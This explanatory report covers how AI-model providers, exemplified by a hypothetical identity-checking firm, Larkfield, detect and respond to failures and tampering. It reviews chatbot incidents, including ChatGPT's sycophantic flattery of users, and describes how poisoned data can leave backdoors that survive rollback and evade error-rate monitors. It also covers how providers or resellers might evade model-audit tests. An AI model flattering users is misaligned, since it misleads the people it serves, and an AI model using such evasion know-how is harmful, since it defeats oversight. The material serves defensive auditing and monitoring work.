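The case for quick attention became stronger on 24 November 2026, when the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which warns of attackers who use AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that the attackers run programs written for authorised security tests. These programs work faster and search more thoroughly than human attackers, learn from each failure at once and cost little to run. In minutes, they can find a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years. The security company Infrawatch has found 8,105 machines running such programs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance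 to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

The warning is about computer break-ins, so it applies more to Larkfield's model files than to masks held up to a camera. An agent that finds a password at 17:30 on Friday could replace the weights that evening. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* adds that such agents adapt when they meet resistance, sometimes within minutes. If an engineer blocks one stolen account during the night and then stops watching, the attacker may be using another by morning.

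The same attacks are noisy, and the NCSC considers them easy to detect for now, though later tools may be stealthier. It says ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. It also advises setting tripwires where no legitimate user would go. Larkfield could leave a false password in an old notebook and a decoy model in its store. Nobody has an honest reason to use either, so an alert can ring the on-call phone at any hour with few false alarms.

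Providers may also want AI to sort the alerts and wake someone only for the real ones. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, doesn't think autonomous AI defence is mature enough to rely on, Martin reports. He reasons that defenders, unlike attackers, can't risk breaking things, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. The agency advises organisations to rank defensive actions by risk and automate the safest first, which are often those that advise a person. It also wants more research on how to prove that a supposedly low-risk action is low-risk.

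This is expert judgement, and it is hard to find published measurements of how many real attacks an alert sorter would dismiss. In a related test, after a bug in its programming tool Claude Code, Anthropic had two of its models review the faulty code change. It reports that Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also see the related code, while Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered one bug in a change the company already knew was faulty, whereas a sorter has to pick out the rare real problem among many harmless alerts.

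Larkfield could run its own tests of a sorter by replaying simulated attacks. A sorter that wrongly dismissed one real alarm in 20 would still have about a 5% chance of passing 59 tests in a row, so a convincing trial needs at least 59 tests. The five main alarms go off too rarely to need sorting. Security alerts about odd logins are much more common, and AI could rank and summarise them for an engineer but would not have permission to close any.

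### Five failures and who noticed them

Companies seldom publish the full timeline of an attack on a model. They have published more about chatbot failures, and five cases from 2025 and 2026 have timelines detailed enough to show where the delay occurred. Of these, only the Grok case in May 2025 involved tampering.

| Case | Start | First sign | Who noticed | Repair | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
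| ChatGPT, April 2025 | 24 April | Before release | Some of OpenAI's testers, later users | New instructions on 27 April, rollback from 28 April | Fault in training |
| Grok, May 2025 | 14 May, 3:15 a.m. | The same day | Users and a journalist | Answers back to normal by 15 May | Unauthorised change to the instructions |
| Grok, July 2025 | 7 July, 11 p.m. | Morning of 8 July | Users and xAI | Chatbot disabled about 3 p.m. on 8 July | Faulty update |
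| Claude, 2025 | 5 August | Early August | Users | Fixes from 2 to 18 September | Three faults |
| Claude Code, 2026 | 4 March | Early March | Users | Changes reversed from 7 to 20 April | A bug and two misjudged changes |

An OpenAI update made ChatGPT *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says several training changes probably caused this, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its other evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model.

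OpenAI watched the first two days of full use, over a weekend, and decided by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, so each day's delay mattered. Since staff were already watching, a bigger weekend shift would have gained little. The trouble was that people enjoyed the flattery, so user satisfaction figures looked reassuring. At Larkfield, the acceptance rate could mislead in the same way, because a model that accepts more impostors also produces fewer complaints from rejected customers.

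Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions publicly on the social network X. Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed its system prompt, and the chatbot began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball salaries or streaming services. The Decoder credits New York Times reporter Aric Toler with documenting this first, and CNBC reports that users noticed that afternoon. The answers stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of them, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Newsday observed that xAI didn't explain the change until nearly two days after it was made. The company said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process, but didn't name the person who made it.

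Someone, apparently an insider, had tampered with the prompt. A program that compared the live prompt with the approved one every ten minutes would have revealed the change before 3:30 a.m. The company already had reason to install such a check. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that in February an xAI co-founder blamed an employee for another unapproved change to Grok's prompt.

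xAI promised to publish the prompts, to prevent changes without review, and to set up a team that would watch day and night for bad answers that its automated systems had missed. People who read answers can shorten the detection time as well as the waiting time, at least when the answers are this strange.

Less than eight weeks later, in July, Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic comments. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July that had accidentally brought back old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said it saw the bad answers on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately. At least three hours therefore passed before it switched Grok off.

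xAI described this as a fault, though users made it worse. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes neo-Nazi accounts goading the chatbot, and Musk said it had been too eager to please. Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) adds that, the weekend before, xAI had deliberately told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Comparing the live prompt with the approved one wouldn't have flagged that change, because the company had approved it.

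It is unclear whether the promised team was working by then. CBS News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot on X, posts antisemitic comments, later deleted* reports that xAI thanked "millions of users on X" for helping it identify problems quickly. Even a team that noticed the problems immediately would have needed the authority to switch the chatbot off before anyone had found the cause.

When Anthropic opened an investigation in late August 2025, a routing fault affecting Claude was already about three weeks old. Updates on 25 and 26 August added two more. One inserted Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. The other, which involved the compiler that translates code for the chips, sometimes made the model drop the most probable next word. The symptoms differed between platforms, so the complaints didn't point to one cause.

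One of these faults lasted 56.5 hours on two models, according to a notice that Willison (2025) quotes, but the routing fault lasted a month. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records on 12 September that the company had identified the causes. A night shift would have saved a few hours out of several weeks. Anthropic concedes that when complaints jumped on 29 August, it didn't connect them with that day's routine change to how it spread requests across servers. A chart showing complaints alongside recent changes might have made the connection obvious.

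**Claude Code in 2026.** Anthropic reversed the three changes behind this decline after 34, 15 and 4 days. The first was a deliberate decision to make the model reason less by default so that it answered faster. The second was a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce. The third was the instruction to write shorter answers. Nolan (2026) reported the complaints in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* on 14 April, nine days before the company published its explanation.

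Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the same version that customers have, and plans to release risky changes gradually. A gradual release would help Larkfield too. If a new model with a 6% error rate handles only 1% of checks on its first day, it makes 40 extra errors instead of 4,000. But random audits would include only about five of the new model's 1,000 checks, so Larkfield would have to assign some auditors specifically to that model.

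Users could see the bad answers in all five cases. When Larkfield accepts an impostor, the bank sees a successful check, so a similar failure could last longer. The cases also provide little evidence about careful attackers, whose successes may never become public.

### The response, in order

After an alarm, Larkfield should preserve the logs, compare the live model with the signed copy, restrict or roll back the service, find the cause, and decide whether to retrain. The first two steps take little effort and customers don't notice them, so an auditor should be able to start both after finding a single suspicious match. If a tenth of the model's errors are wrongly accepted impostors, the audits find about one a day, so someone can examine each of them.

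The team needs to preserve the records of logins and changes, the settings, the pictures behind the alarm, and a copy of the weights in memory. Restarting a faulty server erases weights that an attacker changed only in memory, so engineers should stop sending customers to one server and leave it running for the investigation. A program should copy this evidence, because in the example each hour of delay admits another 42 impostors. Privacy rules can also hinder the investigation, as they did at Anthropic, so Larkfield should agree with its clients in advance which pictures investigators may keep and view.

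Staff need to compare the live model with the signed copy, checking the threshold and surrounding code as well as the weights. They need to run the comparison from a separate machine in case an intruder controls the server. If the copies match, poisoned training data, evasion or an innocent fault could still be the cause of a problem. A comparison of the weights would not have caught Anthropic's compiler bug, for instance.

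Engineers should therefore run the same pictures through the live service and through the signed package on a clean machine, and compare the distances. They should repeat the test many times under normal load, because the compiler bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on.

Staff can restrict the model or roll it back. A restriction limits the harm while they work out what happened. Larkfield could lower the threshold ε, which rejects more impostors but also more genuine customers, or stop automatically approving accounts with high credit limits. Those accounts require 5,000 checks a day, ten times what the auditors can handle, so most of the customers would have to wait. Clients should know beforehand that this could happen, or the on-call engineer will hesitate to impose a restriction.

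Rollback works if the new version caused the problem and the old one is sound. Suppose Larkfield released models in February, May and August, and learns in September about the dishonest labeller who worked from March to May. Rolling back from the August model to the May one would restore a model that may have learned from the same bad pictures. If the labeller planted a backdoor that someone uses five times a day, the error rate would look normal after the rollback, so staff would think they had fixed the problem.

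According to the source record, February's model is the last one from before the labeller started. If the auditors have a pair of pictures that the model wrongly accepted, engineers should also run that pair through all three versions. An old version that accepts the pair is unsafe, but one that rejects it may still have a backdoor for another victim. Larkfield must restore the old threshold together with the old weights, since a threshold chosen for one model may be far too loose for another. It should also practise the whole procedure, because if a rollback took 24 hours, as OpenAI's did, the attack in the example would admit 1,000 more impostors.

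A common way to find the cause of a problem is *ablation*, which means removing one part at a time and seeing whether the problem disappears. xAI used it to trace a problem to three lines in Grok's instructions. Larkfield can do the same with recent code changes and, more slowly, with its data suppliers.

Investigators may stop at the first cause they find and miss others. Anthropic's two cases each had three causes, and in the 2025 case all three were active at once. A repair can also expose another fault. In August 2025 Anthropic removed an old workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem, and the removal exposed the deeper compiler bug. If the evidence points to an insider, someone outside the model team should lead the investigation, because otherwise the person responsible may be helping with it.

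**Decide whether to retrain.** If an intruder altered the weights or the threshold after signing, Larkfield can restore the signed package and close the way in. Retraining would take ten days and wouldn't fix the problem. If the training data or code was bad, Larkfield has to retrain from scratch without the bad part and keep the restrictions in place until the new model has passed its tests. A team that retrains before finding the cause may plant the same backdoor again. For an evasion attack, new training pictures that show the trick may help, as may a better live-person check.

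None of this closes the accounts that impostors have already opened. After the weekend with altered weights, Larkfield would have about 290,000 checks to reconsider. If it has kept the pictures, it can run them all through the signed model and send the auditors only the cases where the two models disagree. There would be roughly 2,900 of these, which would take the auditors six days. The banks should get the names as the auditors confirm them.

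## How an outsider can test a provider's claims

A bank that sends its customers' selfies to Larkfield can't see the company's model weights, training data or on-call rota. The bank usually knows only what Larkfield advertises.

### What the claims leave out

In *Who's verifying your verifier?*, the chief technology officer of Veriff, an identity-verification company, writes that "we build and own our entire verification stack in-house". Veriff contrasts this with competitors that combine services from many suppliers, which it says leaves nobody clearly responsible when something goes wrong. This is a reasonable selling point, but Veriff doesn't mention whether it trained its models from scratch or adapted someone else's, or where the training pictures came from. A company that had adapted an open-weight model could make much the same claim.

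Incode, another identity-verification company, is more specific, describing its models for face recognition, live-person checks and document analysis as custom-built, with "no third-party AI components". Taken literally, this rules out a base model from another developer, but "custom" often means adapted, so a customer should ask whether Incode started from one. Incode says it trains on billions of real verifications, employs over 200 labellers and uses more than 120 tools to generate artificial examples of fraud. It doesn't say who made those tools, or whether it used its models' past answers as training labels.

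Incode lists "drift detection" under the monitoring of its models, but "24/7 monitoring" under incidents and continuity, next to disaster recovery. The 24/7 monitoring may therefore check whether the servers are running rather than whether the models' answers are right. Neither company publishes an alarm threshold or a response time alongside these claims, though they may well share both with customers in confidence.

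Incode also cites outside tests, including a first place in NIST's face-recognition rankings. These are much better evidence of accuracy than a company's own description, but they can't rule out a backdoor.

### The evidence to ask for

| Question | Proof that would answer it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| How did each model begin? | The name of the base model, or logs and checkpoints from a run that started with random weights | The provider trained it on poisoned data |
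| Where did the data come from? | The supplier, date and labeller of 50 training pictures that the auditor picks at random | A trusted supplier delivered poison |
| Is the approved model the one in use? | A hash of the signed package, given to the auditor at release and recomputed on a live server | The model had a backdoor before anyone signed it |
| What sets off an alarm? | The figures measured, their baselines and limits, and last year's false alarms | Attacks are too rare to move the figures |
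| How fast do staff respond? | Time-stamped records of past alarms, including nights and weekends | Staff respond quickly to the wrong alarms |
| How long does detection take? | Results of every rehearsed attack, including those that nobody noticed | Real attackers use a method that nobody rehearsed |

An auditor can check a provider's claim to have trained a model from scratch by repeating a small part of the training. If Larkfield saved a checkpoint every six hours during its ten-day run, the auditor can pick one of the 40 intervals and have the company train again from the checkpoint at its start. The result should match the next checkpoint, apart from rounding differences. The auditor should also measure how much the weights changed in each of the other intervals, because swapping in a base model partway through would cause a sudden jump.

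Providers have a good reason to keep alarm thresholds secret, since an attacker who knows them can stay just below them. A customer can instead ask how long the provider would take to notice attacks of various sizes. Larkfield would take about five days to notice 1,000 extra errors a day, and centuries to notice five a day if it relied on the error rate alone. If a provider promises to detect errors in real time, the customer should ask how it learns the right answers that quickly, and how many live cases people check each day.

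The most convincing proof is a *planted fault*, which the provider's managers agree to but the staff on watch don't know about. For example, an auditor could replace about one in a hundred of the cases waiting for Larkfield's human checkers with a pair of pictures that the model is known to have wrongly accepted. This would raise the error rate in the audits from 2% to about 3% without affecting any real customers. The cumulative-sum alarm should go off after about five days on average. A working alarm has only about a 2% chance of staying silent for two weeks, so silence for that long would suggest that the alarm is broken or that the checkers are overlooking impostors.

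To test after-hours monitoring, the auditor could plant a second fault on a Friday evening by changing the threshold ε on a spare server that has the usual monitoring but serves no customers. Larkfield's software should detect the change within about ten minutes, and the on-call engineer should respond within another 15. Both tests show only that the company can detect these kinds of faults, but few documents could provide as much evidence of that.

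### Testing a face matcher from outside

Customers can also run some tests without the provider's help. The bank could photograph 100 volunteers and their identity documents, and keep the pictures as a private reference set. Matching each selfie with the right document gives 100 genuine pairs, and matching it with other people's documents gives up to 9,900 false ones. The bank should send these pairs through its normal app, among real customers' submissions, so that Larkfield can't easily recognise them and treat them differently.

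The bank sees only "same person" or "different people", not the distances. But if the answer for the same pair changes, the weights, the threshold or the surrounding code has changed.

If a new model disagrees with the old one on 1% of ordinary pairs, the bank needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one changed answer. It needs fewer if it uses difficult pairs, such as siblings or a selfie blurred until the answer is about to flip. If the models disagree on 20% of those, 14 pairs are enough.

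The bank shouldn't send too many pictures, or Larkfield may suspect it of copying the model. The contract can permit testing without revealing which pictures the bank will use.

These pairs can't confirm the advertised error rate. At 2%, the bank would expect six errors in 300 ordinary pairs but could easily see anything from two to eleven. A changed answer doesn't mean the new model is worse, since every honest retraining changes some answers. The bank should compare the dates of changes with the updates Larkfield has announced, and ask about any that don't match. A backdoor that was already in the model when the bank first ran its pairs would never show up as a changed answer.

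### Testing a language model from outside

Larkfield is also a customer when it runs its chatbot on a supplier's model. A chatbot's answers vary, so the tester has to collect many and compare them statistically.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a formal test. The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model, A, and to the service under test, B. For any two answers to a prompt, the test counts the positions at which both have the same token, then calculates

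difference = (average within A) + (average within B) − 2 × (average between A and B)

If A and B are the same model, answers from A should resemble answers from B as much as answers from the same model resemble each other, so the difference between these two similarities should be close to zero. To decide how large a difference is suspicious, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and see what differences arise by chance.

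With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically detected compressed or watermarked models 77.4% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at less than $1 per test. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's released weights. A provider can also cause a difference by compressing a model to save money or by setting it up wrongly, so the results don't show that the companies were cheating.

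*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for model changes that is cheap enough for customers to run every hour. The test sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when nobody has changed the model, so the test compares averages over several requests. The researchers tried it on 290 altered versions of five open models, many with very small changes. They measured how often an altered model scored higher than an unaltered one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Their test reached 91.5%, against 67.0% for Gao and colleagues' test, and running it hourly would cost $0.14 a year instead of $146.

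They also monitored 189 commercial services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Two of the providers they contacted declined to give details, and two didn't reply. Without the providers' records, outsiders can't tell how many of the 37 were real. The method also needs token probabilities, and only 23% of the services they could reach on one large marketplace supplied them.

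The same group removed that requirement in a later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). The tester sets the model to pick the most probable token every time, then searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied. On these prompts the model's output switches between the two tokens, but even a tiny change to the weights tends to make it output the same one every time.

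The test sends each of five such prompts three times. An unchanged model that picks between two tokens at random will give the same token all three times on a quarter of prompts, but will do so on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 tests. Hourly testing would still produce about nine false alarms a year, so a customer should wait to see whether a change lasts. In a 23-day trial on 53 services, the researchers counted only changes that persisted for at least four days. They found eight, one of which matched a provider's public announcement that it had replaced one model with another. They couldn't find suitable prompts for about a fifth of the services they searched.

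A customer may also buy access through a reseller who claims to pass requests on to a well-known model but secretly uses a cheaper one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test for this. The tester repeatedly asks the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they choose most often, so the tester can compare the reseller's answers with 5,000 stored answers from the official service.

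A chi-squared test on each of the five questions gives a value pⱼ, the probability of a difference at least that large if the models are the same. Miao and colleagues combine the five with

T = average of tan(π(½ − pⱼ))

p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

Suppose four questions provide no evidence, with pⱼ = 0.5, and the fifth has pⱼ = 0.0001. The first four add zero to T and the fifth adds about 3,183, so the combined p is 0.0005. One revealing question is therefore enough, which helps if the reseller recognises the other four and sends them to the real model.

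| Test | Answers collected per test | Reported result | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, long answers | About 250 | Typically detects 77.4% of compressed or watermarked models | A trusted copy, or earlier answers |
| Chauvin and colleagues, token probabilities | 10 | Ranks altered above unaltered models 91.5% of the time | A service that reveals probabilities |
| Chauvin and colleagues, tied tokens | 15 | Ranks altered above unaltered models 90% of the time | Prompts with a tie |
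| Miao and colleagues, short choices | 250 | Over 99.5% correct for the four models in the cost analysis | Access to the official service |

The last figure is the highest partly because replacing a whole model is easier to detect than altering one slightly. Miao and colleagues' test costs between $0.003 and $0.048 for those four models, plus a one-time cost of up to $0.96 for the stored answers. It can also flag a reseller that uses the right model with a different system prompt or settings.

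A dishonest provider can try to evade all these tests by recognising them. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a provider that substitutes another model for only some requests, and recommends test prompts that look just like ordinary traffic. The paper's test requires a complete copy of the genuine model, so it can't be used on most closed models. Providers can also obstruct a test unintentionally. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from some models on one marketplace, which blocked requests for a single token.

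A pass means only that the test found no difference on the prompts it used. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an investigation of unofficial resellers, warns that a pass does not certify that a service uses the model it claims. Larkfield could cheaply run the tied-token test on its chatbot every day, but the test would probably miss a backdoor that activates only on a rare trigger.

### What the rules require

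A customer can also ask which rules a provider follows. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) is a European standard from December 2025. In a standard like this, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

| Subject | Shall | Should |
|---|---|---|
| External components | Assess their AI-specific risks; justify in writing the use of any poorly documented or poorly secured model | Make sure that outside providers follow the standard |
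| Hashes | Release hashes of model components that others receive | – |
| Changes | Keep an audit trail for models, datasets and prompts; tell users before updating a model | Log changes to system prompts and other settings |
| Monitoring | Log what the system and its users do | Analyse the logs for drift, poisoning and anomalies; monitor performance over time |

ETSI doesn't require anyone to train models in-house, so a company that buys all its models can comply. Performance monitoring is only a recommendation, and ETSI sets no thresholds or response times for it. A provider could meet every "shall" in the table without measuring its live model's accuracy. The hash requirement wouldn't help Larkfield's clients, because they receive answers and not model files. They would benefit more from the duty to announce updates, because they could compare the announcements with their own test results.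 A customer can make the recommendations binding by writing them into the contract.

The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires them to stay accurate, robust and secure throughout their life, with measures against data poisoning and evasion where appropriate. Article 72 requires their providers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data after release.

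In July 2026 the EU postponed many of these duties because, according to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan.

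The postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. Article 72 is in a later chapter, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in Chapter III, so Article 72 will probably have little effect before December 2027. Systems already on the market when those rules take effect are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design.

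Larkfield may never have to comply with either article. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification, which means finding out who someone is from a distance, but excludes systems that only confirm people are who they claim to be, such as Larkfield's face matcher. A provider that also searches a database for an unknown face might be covered. A bank shouldn't assume that the Act obliges its identity checker to monitor anything, and should ask the provider which of its systems it considers high-risk and why.

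### A break-in that no model test would reveal

Sumsub, like Larkfield, checks identities for other companies. In July 2024 an attacker sent it a malicious attachment through an outside company's support-ticket system and gained access to an internal system used for customer support. Sumsub discovered this only in January 2026, during a security review, according to its *Security Incident Update* (2026). The exposed data were mainly names, with some email addresses and phone numbers.

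Sumsub failed to notice the intrusion for 18 months, but it found no sign of unauthorised activity after July 2024, so the intruder may not have had access for that whole time. The *Security Notice* from Ndax, an affected customer, dates the discovery to 22 January and Sumsub's warning to its customers to 2 February, 11 days later.

Sumsub reports that the break-in did not affect its live identity checks. Its models would therefore have given the same answers as before, and neither performance monitoring, even around the clock, nor a bank's private reference set would have revealed the break-in. Sumsub also says that it undergoes regular independent audits under SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two widely used security standards, so such a certificate doesn't guarantee that a company will notice an intruder quickly.

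Customers' data can also leak outside the provider's systems. Sumsub (2025) attributed an earlier exposure of user data to a contractor that had connected a customer's software to Sumsub's service. The contractor had left access credentials publicly visible, and anyone who used them would have appeared to be the customer.

A bank should ask about the provider's whole company as well as its model. It should find out which support staff and contractors can see the bank's customer data, whether anyone watches those systems at night, and how long past intruders went unnoticed. The contract should also set a deadline for reporting a break-in, counted from the day the provider discovers it.
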